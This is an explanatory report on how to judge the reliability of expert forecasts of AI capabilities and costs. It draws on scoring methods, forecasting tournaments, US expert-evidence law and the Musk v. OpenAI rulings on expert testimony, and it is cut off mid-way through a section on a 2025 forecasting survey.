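# How to assess the reliability of expert forecasts of AI capabilities and costs

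## What makes a forecast about AI reliable?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence predict what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and at what cost. Researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters all make them, in forms ranging from interview remarks to numerical probabilities that are later scored. Governments and companies depend on them because they often have to decide on safety rules or research budgets before the facts are known. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that in the space of five years, expert dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do) moved from mid-century toward the near term. A shift that large raises doubts about both the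 older dates and the newer ones.

In this report, a forecast is reliable if its author's stated confidence is justified, whether or not the forecast comes true.

### Measurements, estimates, forecasts and audit conclusions

A measurement describes a system that already exists. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. On 8 May 2026, METR put the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. The tasks may be badly chosen or the scoring sloppy, but someone with access could already run the tasks again to check the result.

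*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, includes a forecast of the same quantity. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel on AI for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median answer among experts was 3.4 hours. Nobody can make a final judgment of that forecast's accuracy until the year is over.

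An estimate concerns an existing fact that the people who know it have not disclosed. xAI is in a position to know what it spent on training its model Grok 4, but outsiders have to infer it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the figure largely from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and attaches "significant uncertainty" to the result. Ukrainska Pravda presented the estimate as fact in its headline, *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*, though the article credits Epoch and writes "approximately".

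Epoch AI calculates such a figure for a different set of models by dividing the total computation by the amount a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. Both the hourly amount and the price are partly guesses. Epoch assumes that the main phase of training uses between 15% and 35% of a chip's peak speed, and that an hour on a chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00. The highest estimate these ranges allow is 4.7 times the lowest. Waiting won't settle which estimate is right unless the actual figures are disclosed.

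An audit conclusion is an outside body's judgement on whether an AI system or its developer meets stated criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is close to this, though less than a full audit. It finds that the safety frameworks of the large AI companies "have weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes closer inspections, in which outsiders examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow, sometimes by repeating the tests. Audit conclusions depend on a standard as well as on facts, so two auditors can agree about the facts in every document and still disagree about what counts as weak.

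### Why the outcome alone proves little

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI system a 70% chance of passing an exam by December, and it fails. The forecast may still have been good, because three in ten events with a true chance of 70% do not happen. A forecast can also be right by luck. If thousands of people guess, some will be right, and their guesses will look like insight.

A long record separates luck from skill better than any single outcome. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by Mellers and colleagues, describes forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which a research team put the most accurate forecasters each year into elite teams. Two years in a row, these forecasters' accuracy did not fall back toward the average, as it should have if they had only been lucky. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good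 forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which draws on the same research programme, lists past performance in the same broad domain first among the correlates of accuracy. It also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so luck probably played some part in their selection.

Forecasters' track records also have limits as evidence. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as they did, in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they also underestimated the scores language models would reach on three other tests. All four errors probably have the same cause, the surprising speed at which language models improved, so they shouldn't be counted as independent.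 As Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival of AGI, because it hasn't occurred.

A reader therefore also has to look at how the forecaster reached the answer. Three tests cover most of what the reader needs to check, and they closely follow what American federal courts require of expert witnesses.

- Sufficient evidence: are the facts and data behind the opinion enough to support a claim of that strength?
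- Sound method: is the way of getting from data to conclusion known to work for such questions, or can somebody show that it does?
- Faithful application: did the forecaster carry out the method as described, and does the conclusion claim no more than the method yields?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* offers a test case. In it, Dan Mayland predicts that driverless cars will provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

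Mayland's evidence was a baseline of 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024, together with figures from the driverless-taxi company Waymo and a Goldman Sachs analysis, from which he inferred that the number doubles each year. This evidence supports a rough figure for 2027 but is weak support for one for 2030. The baseline also covers only Waymo, and Mayland himself wondered whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would report as openly. He extended the doubling into the future after looking at how other technologies spread, which was slowly at first, then rapidly, then hardly at all. This method works as long as the rapid phase lasts, and it is unclear whether that will be six years.

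The third test is to redo the arithmetic, which takes only a calculator. Doubling 0.27% three times gives 2.16%, and six times gives 17.28%, so Mayland's figures follow from the method he described. The decimal place in 17.3% is harder to justify, because Mayland says a year of flat growth would change his forecast dramatically. One such year would lower the 2030 figure to 8.6%.

### Settling and scoring a forecast

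Scoring a forecast begins with resolution, which means settling the question by a rule that its writers fixed beforehand. The details of that rule can decide the answer. The same panel had to say how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland noticed that this all but rules out 2027, since even a correct proof published in 2026 would come too late. He gave 2027 a 2% chance and 2030 a 40% chance. The 2% reflects the waiting period, so quoting it as his opinion of AI's mathematical ability would misrepresent him.

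Some forecasting questions are resolved by vote. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asks how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists. The answer is partly a forecast of what panelists will say, which is easy to confuse with a forecast of the event itself. The institute revised an early report on the panel after an error involving this sort of framing.

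Once enough questions have resolved, readers can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early check of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

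The same paper introduced what people now call the Brier score. In today's usual form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0. The score is the average squared gap between the probabilities $f_i$ and the outcomes $o_i$:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect and lower is better. (Brier summed the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

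In an invented example, seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives each event a 90% chance is off by 0.1 on seven of them and by 0.9 on the other three, so the average squared error is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. A forecaster who claims no knowledge and says 50% every time also gets 0.25, even though the 90% forecasts leaned the right way on seven events. Saying 70% each time gives a lower error of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

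The tie at 0.25 is no accident. For anyone who gives the same probability $f$ to every event, when a share $p$ of the events happens, the score works out as

$$(f - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by forecasting 70%, and 0.25 by forecasting either 90% or 50%, which are both 20 percentage points away. Lower scores are better, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. Brier wanted this because he thought other scoring schemes led forecasters to state something other than what they believed.

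Ten events is still a very small sample. Even if the 90% forecast were exactly right for each event and the events were independent, seven or fewer would happen about 7% of the time.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who gives each of ten events a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated if seven happen, but the forecasts don't help predict which seven. In Brier's own example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42 on his original scale, where lower is better and scores are twice those on today's scale. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19 on the same scale.

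### A score needs a rival

In 1884, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts that were correct more than 95% of the time, according to the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Tornadoes are so rare that forecasting "no tornado" every day would also have been correct nearly all the time.

Brier scores share the problem, because the floor $p(1-p)$ depends only on the questions. If one event in twenty happens, saying 5% every time scores 0.0475. A score of 0.05 on those questions is therefore worse than always forecasting the base rate, while 0.20 on the seven-in-ten questions above is slightly better. For this reason, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns against comparing Brier scores across different samples. It recommends a skill score, the proportion by which a forecast improves on a standard forecast. Compared with always saying 50%, the forecaster who said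 70% improves by 16%, and the one who said 90% does not improve at all.

Even when scores are put on a scale that is easier to read, a forecaster's score still needs to be compared with a rival's. The Brier Index, which came into use in March 2026 on a leaderboard for AI forecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, puts constant coin-flip odds at 50% and perfect foresight at 100%, but it does not change the rankings.

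The two simplest baselines for judging a forecast require no knowledge of the subject. One, which meteorologists call persistence, assumes that today's value won't change. The other assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters beat neither baseline on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have resolved, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

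AI capabilities change quickly, so a forecast that the trend will continue is usually harder to beat than a forecast of no change. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. A forecast of no change would have been 1.5 hours for December, but within three weeks METR's figure for Mythos was double that. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019. If that also holds at the 80% success rate, 1.5 hours grows to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is the experts' median. The experts may have reasoned quite differently, but if the year did end at 3.4 hours, their success would be no evidence that they knew more than someone who had only extended the trend.

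The trend extrapolation also depends on the period used to estimate the trend. With a doubling every four months, the same calculation gives more than six hours. Whoever compares a forecast with the trend should choose that period before the outcome is known. Otherwise, they can choose one that makes the trend as easy or as hard to beat as they like.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert forecaster can be a domain expert, chosen for knowledge of the subject, or a superforecaster, chosen for a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Organisers do not require either to have the other's qualification. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes over 330 domain experts (computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists) and 60 superforecasters. The superforecasters either finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency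 of the US intelligence community, or hold a certificate from the company Good Judgment Inc.

The word "superforecaster" is also used more loosely. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the criteria vary between studies, and that recent studies use the word to mean the pooled forecast of a group of expert forecasters. This matters when someone claims that an AI system forecasts at "superforecaster level", because matching a group's pooled forecast is much harder than matching one member's. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals.

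A group's forecasts also reflect how its members came to be in it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers five groups that forecast AGI. Heads of AI companies see the next systems first, but they are in the business because they believe in it, and they need to raise money. Researchers who publish on AI understand the technology, but a specialist in one type of algorithm may not be good at judging trends across the whole field. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus seem unusually keen on AI. The superforecasters of 2022 lacked expertise in AI, while Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who understand AI better, is also more drawn to the idea that it will matter enormously. The year by which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI ranges from 2026, for the company heads, to 2047, for the superforecasters of 2022, though the groups answered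 in different years and did not all use the same definition.

For forecasts of AGI, Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for giving more weight to either domain expertise or superforecasting skill. AI Impacts' rough ranking of factors associated with accuracy puts domain expertise sixth, behind factors such as time spent thinking and working in teams. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, write that subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own area, but also that superforecasting skill does not necessarily carry over from one domain to another. They work at an investment firm's laboratory that builds an AI forecaster, so they have some interest in comparisons that make humans look bad. It is useful for organisers to publish experts' and superforecasters' answers separately, because the two groups sometimes nearly agree and sometimes differ widely.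 Their medians on the time-horizon question were six minutes apart, but the domain experts' probability for the Olympiad gold medal was nearly four times the superforecasters'.

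## How do courts test an expert's opinion, and what happened when the subject was AI?

American federal courts accept expert witnesses much as organisers choose domain experts for a forecasting panel. A witness can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and does not need a record of accurate predictions. But qualified people can hold badly supported opinions, so if the other side objects, the judge also examines the opinion before a jury hears it.

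Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs that examination. Three of its requirements correspond to the tests of sufficient evidence, sound method and faithful application.

### What Rule 702 requires

The party that offers the expert has to convince the judge. Under the wording in force since 1 December 2023, which appears in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, that party must show that it is "more likely than not" that:

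- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion is what those methods yield when someone applies them reliably to the case at hand.

The "more likely than not" standard applies to these requirements, not to the truth of the opinion. An expert who gives an event a 10% chance can satisfy the rule if the estimate comes from enough data and a reliable method.

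Requirement (b) is about quantity. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a reference manual for judges, illustrates it with the case of a man who blamed his cancer on asbestos fibres from his father's work clothes. Two experts agreed with him, but neither had any information about how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work. However much the experts knew about asbestos, the courts rejected their opinions because this essential fact was missing.

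The 2023 amendment was partly a response to the many federal judges who were letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data and had applied the method properly. The Supreme Court had already assigned these questions to judges, and the amendment wrote the burden of proof into the rule itself. Juries still consider smaller complaints. For instance, if the judge finds that an expert has a sufficient basis, the other side can still tell the jury that the expert hasn't read every study.

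The other problem was that experts overstated their conclusions. Requirement (d) used to be that the expert had "reliably applied" the method, and it is now that the opinion reflects a reliable application. The change matters when an expert applies the method properly but then claims more than the results support. In one case, an expert used mobile-phone records to testify to a phone's precise location, although the technology could only place it within a general area. An AI forecaster whose data support "some time in the 2030s" would make the same mistake by testifying to 2034.

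### What the Supreme Court cases add

Many American courts used to admit a scientific technique only if it had gained "general acceptance" among scientists in the field, a standard from a 1923 case about lie detectors. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was no longer the sole test in federal courts. The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical analysis and a reanalysis of earlier data on patients, and the trial court had excluded their testimony because scientists did not generally accept these methods for proving the cause.

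The Supreme Court told judges to assess reliability themselves and suggested five factors:

- whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could test it;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards and controls govern its use;
- how widely scientists in the field accept it.

None of the five factors is decisive, and judges may consider others. When the Bendectin case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, the court still rejected the experts' testimony. The experts had prepared their research only for the litigation and had not explained their methods. The judges said they had only the experts' qualifications, conclusions and assurances, which was not enough.

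The error rate is the most difficult of these factors for AI forecasters. People who answer many short-term questions can offer their Brier scores as a rough equivalent, but nobody can yet do the same for forecasts of AGI.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the plaintiff argued that PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had promoted his lung cancer. His experts cited four studies of people and one in which infant mice developed a different cancer. Of the four human studies, two found no statistically significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and one involved people who had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Court found an "analytical gap" between these studies and the experts' conclusion, and said the experts had filled it only with their own authority. Someone who uses an AI system's benchmark score to predict how many jobs will be lost has a similar gap to close.

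Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of the ruling. He thought the majority had rejected the studies one at a time, when a scientist may reach a conclusion from all of them together. His objection has some merit for AI forecasts, which seldom depend on a single decisive study. But an expert who relies on the whole body of evidence still has to explain how it supports the conclusion.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the reliability requirement to all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience. A tyre analyst planned to testify that a defect had caused a tyre to fail. He used his own four-factor test to check for other causes and found some signs of improper inflation, but still ruled it out. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony and said that experts must be as rigorous in court as experts in their field are in their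 ordinary work.

The Court gave judges wide freedom to choose the factors that suit the subject, so not every expert needs laboratory proof. For a perfume tester who says he can distinguish 140 odours, for example, a judge might ask whether others in the trade would accept the way he prepares. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) quotes a more demanding official note to Rule 702, under which witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how it leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they applied it to the facts. Many AI forecasts rely on this kind of judgement, but few include such an explanation.

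### Stuart Russell's four opinions

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they had betrayed promises to keep the company a nonprofit. His lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) puts his rate at $5,000 an hour. OpenAI asked the court to exclude his testimony. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the request on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She found Russell qualified and then considered his four opinions.

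Russell's first opinion was that AI is a powerful and transformative technology. His second was that it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction unless people invest in understanding and controlling it. OpenAI objected that Russell had offered no opinion on its safety practices. The judge admitted both opinions because they could still help a jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. Both opinions are modest and include no date or probability, so it is hard to imagine an event that would prove either wrong.

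The third opinion was that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks. OpenAI's lawyers argued that this rested on Russell's say-so and an anonymous news article, which is essentially the complaint in *Joiner*. The judge disagreed, citing his long experience, including his work on AI safety policy, and his evidence of massive private investment in AI. That investment is good evidence of companies' incentives but much weaker evidence of governments'. For governments, the ruling seems to depend on Russell's experience, and the judge did not explain how that experience led to his conclusion.

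She excluded the fourth opinion, that the risks of AI could become "potentially catastrophic" if nobody addressed them adequately. Russell had cited probabilities that AI would cause human extinction. OpenAI objected that these were unsourced hearsay (out-of-court statements offered as true) and that he had not analysed them himself. At a pretrial conference, Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own. He could not present the probabilities to the jury, because an expert may not simply pass on what others have said.

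The judge also cited Rule 403, which allows a court to exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. She found that the fourth opinion failed this test to the extent that it relied on unsupported assertions of extinction probabilities. Jurors who hear a probability of human extinction may find it hard to disregard, whatever its source.

Experts can still use other people's numbers. Under Rule 703, an expert may rely on hearsay if experts in the field would reasonably do so, although the rule limits what the jury can hear of it. If Russell had taken an existing survey of AI researchers, examined who had answered and how the organisers had worded the question, and then given his own probability, he would have had a much better reply to the hearsay objection. The finding of prejudice might also have been narrower, since it concerned unsupported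 figures. The judge found this support for the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe unfit for a jury, but she did not decide whether the claim was true.

The restriction held when the trial began. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that on 30 April the judge told the lawyers Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. AP reports that Russell told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. He also predicted that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage.

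Musk also testified and told the jury that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as next year. That forecast is bolder and more precise than anything AP attributes to Russell. But Musk testified as a party, not as an expert, so nobody had screened his forecasting under Rule 702.

### The damages estimate

In the same order, the judge admitted a numerical estimate that was also open to serious doubt. C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, put the share of OpenAI's value attributable to Musk's contributions at 50 to 75%. He based this range on four things:

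- Musk's share of the money that OpenAI received before he left in 2018;
- the stake proposed for Musk in an ownership table that the founders drew up in 2017;
- Musk's current stake in his own AI company, xAI;
- Musk's contributions other than money.

The defendants said that Wazzan had used no accepted methodology and had cherry-picked convenient factors. The judge replied that Silicon Valley start-ups are unusual things to value and that the facts of the case were fairly new, so the lack of an accepted method did not bar his testimony. Wazzan had explained why each factor mattered and how together they produced the range, and he had drawn on financial literature and his experience of funding start-ups. The judge wrote that the issue was not whether she agreed with him. She said the cherry-picking objection concerned how much weight the testimony deserved, which the jury could consider.

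There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. It is unclear how much Musk's stake in xAI, which he launched in 2023, reveals about his contribution to OpenAI, which he had left five years earlier. The order gives no error rate for this way of combining the four factors, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure one, because no later event will reveal Musk's true share of OpenAI's value.

Even so, Wazzan presented the figure as his own and showed where it came from, which Russell had not done with the extinction probabilities. OpenAI's lawyers could question Wazzan about the xAI stake, or ask how the range changed without it. They could not usefully have questioned Russell about how other people had arrived at their probabilities, because he had not analysed those probabilities. A forecast is easier to test when people can examine how it was made, though it may still be wrong.

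A stricter judge might have excluded Wazzan. Judge Gonzalez Rogers relied on a 2022 appeals decision when she addressed cherry-picking. The National Academies advise caution with cases from before the 2023 amendment because some courts had been leaving too much to juries. She did follow the order the amended rule requires, finding that Wazzan had adequately explained his estimate before she left the rest to the jury. Appeals courts overturn such decisions only when a judge has misapplied the legal framework or abused her discretion, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same expert without either being reversed.

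### What it means when a court admits an opinion

A court's decision to admit an expert's opinion is only weak evidence that the opinion is right. Two experts who contradict each other can both testify. If the other side does not object, the judge does not have to make any findings about reliability.

Appeals courts can also reverse judges who go further. The 2022 decision that Judge Gonzalez Rogers relied on, *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch*, was about a cabin that burned down. A fire investigator concluded that a pilot light had ignited vapours from an oil stain on the deck. Both sides accepted his qualifications and method, but the trial judge excluded his opinion as speculative and at odds with eyewitnesses. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling because weighing the expert's conclusion against the eyewitnesses was the jury's job.

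Courts therefore leave a great deal to cross-examination. OpenAI's lawyers used theirs to establish that Russell was not assessing the company's structure or its specific safety policies, according to Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI*. Nearly the same argument had failed to keep him out of court in March. It was a poor reason to exclude him, but jurors still had good reason to be careful about what they concluded from his testimony.

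It is not known what the jurors thought of this testimony. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that they deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict on 18 May and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on the filing deadline, the verdict doesn't show whether Russell was right about AI or Wazzan about the 50 to 75%.

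### Can judges assess new science?

In his partial dissent in *Daubert*, Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the majority was requiring or allowing judges to become "amateur scientists". Under the older standard, a judge could more or less check whether most scientists in the field accepted a method. Now she has to understand the method well enough to say whether it works, often in a field she has never studied.

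A case about STRmix, a program that analyses DNA mixed from several people, gives some support to his worry, because at least one of the two courts that assessed the program got the science wrong. The trial judge found the program not reliable enough and excluded its results. The appeals court found it reliable, citing tests on laboratory-made mixtures, more than 50 peer-reviewed articles, and a finding that the program correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1% of the time.

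Judges don't have to do the science themselves. The expert's side has to demonstrate reliability, and the other side has a strong incentive to look for flaws. The judge can then ask fairly ordinary questions, such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it fails. Rejecting Russell's extinction probabilities required no knowledge of machine learning, because it was enough to ask whether he had analysed them and whether he believed them. Judging a method by how many experts support it also has dangers, because a sound new method may have few supporters at first.

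This reply is convincing when the flaw is a missing explanation or an untested claim, but less so when the dispute is technical, such as whether a trend in AI performance will continue for another five years. The appeals court in the STRmix case could rely on tests that others had already run. A judge faced with two well-argued forecasts of AGI would have no comparable results.

A lawyer also cannot cross-examine an AI system when the other side offers its output as evidence without an expert to explain it. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to hold such output to the standards of Rule 702. In May 2026, Furman reports, the committee decided not to advance the rule and to have technology experts examine a revised version in the autumn. Panellists at that meeting, on 15 October, struggled to define "AI-generated", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging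 Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

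## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI benchmark scores been?

A judge usually cannot get an error rate for an AI forecaster, but forecasts of benchmark scores are an exception. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Developers and testers publish the scores, so a forecast of the best score can be checked within a year or two, and several groups have compared such forecasts with the actual scores.

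From December 2018 to December 2019, the forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks the field, collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for the questions that had resolved by then. This is better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%, but that comparison overstates the forecasters' skill if most of the events were unlikely. For example, if only one in six happened, saying 17% every time would have scored 0.14.

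### Steinhardt's contests

Forecasters did poorly in the next contest. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had built the MATH benchmark, asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year, but it reached 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. They had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Scores on a video-recognition benchmark also rose somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was slower than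 forecast only on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image-recognition systems can correctly classify pictures altered to fool them.

Minerva's MATH result came out on the day the forecasting question closed. That single result raised the record from 7% to 50%, according to Steinhardt (2023) in *AI forecasting two years in*. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

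Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could give on some questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of a separate forecast for 2026 made without that limit. Steinhardt had paid the superforecasting team Samotsvety about $2,500 for that forecast.

For the second year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

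Steinhardt himself says that these are only two questions. In 2022 he thought AI experts were even worse than the forecasters, and a year later he thought they were better. He guesses that effort explains part of the change. In 2022 he relied on what colleagues had told him in hallways, and in 2023 on formal predictions with a little money at stake.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

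The largest scored test of experts against superforecasters ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in its first published accuracy results, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 89 experts and 80 superforecasters.

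Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their answers online, in groups of only experts or only superforecasters, and could revise their answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), most spent dozens of hours taking part. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and sometimes for predicting other participants' answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

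Four of the outcomes concerned AI benchmarks. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
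| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is the easiest to score, because the event either happened by that date or it did not. It happened, so the outcome counts as 1:

$$\text{Superforecasters: } (0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.955 \qquad \text{Experts: } (0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.835$$

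The worst possible score is 1, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The experts' probability (8.6%) was nearly four times the superforecasters' (2.3%), but their score is only 0.12 better because both groups thought the outcome was very unlikely. A single miss of this kind is weak evidence against either group. Even if the forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 2.3% probability happen about once in 43 questions, and those given 8.6% about once in 12.

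The percentages for the three test scores are probably the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages would average 50%, because results should fall above the forecaster's median as often as below it. By this standard, the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is hardly an error, while the superforecasters' forecasts were clearly too low on all three tests.

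Some of the experts' advantage may have come from more recent information. In the first round, the superforecasters thought there was only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. Minerva's score of 50.3% came out at about that time, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about it before they answered. In a comment on his post, one participant wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he already knew how OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored, months before the public did. Access like that can make one group's forecasts more accurate than another's even if both groups reason equally well.

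### Equal accuracy overall

The experts' lead on AI did not make them more accurate overall. Across the 38 resolved questions, experts answering within their own field did about as well as the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also compared both groups with educated members of the public, who scored much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is roughly the gap between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%.

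The climate questions help explain why the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but only equally well overall. The institute asked how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in 2024. The experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the cost of green hydrogen. In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better. Or people who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, and AI may just have progressed fast enough in those years to make optimistic forecasts more accurate.

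The mix of questions also partly explains why individual forecasters beat neither the no-change baseline nor the trend. The no-change baseline is very unlikely to have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a great deal, so its overall success doesn't show that "no change" is a good forecast for AI. The results do show that the average participant added little to a trend line across this mix of questions.

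The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, and it did a little better against these baselines. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline and none that it beat the trend baseline. To see why a median helps, suppose five people give an event chances of 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%. If the event doesn't happen, their average Brier score is 0.29, while the median forecast of 40% scores 0.16. If it does happen, the average is 0.37 and the median scores 0.36. The median does better in both cases because it leaves out the extreme forecasts, one of which is badly wrong whether or not the event happens.

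Taking the median cancels out errors only when people err in different directions. On the AI questions, nearly everyone in both groups erred in the same direction, so taking the median could not remove the error.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

A more recent group did much better on benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. The results come from Epoch AI, which wrote them up together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are the median forecasts for five benchmarks and for the revenue of three AI companies:

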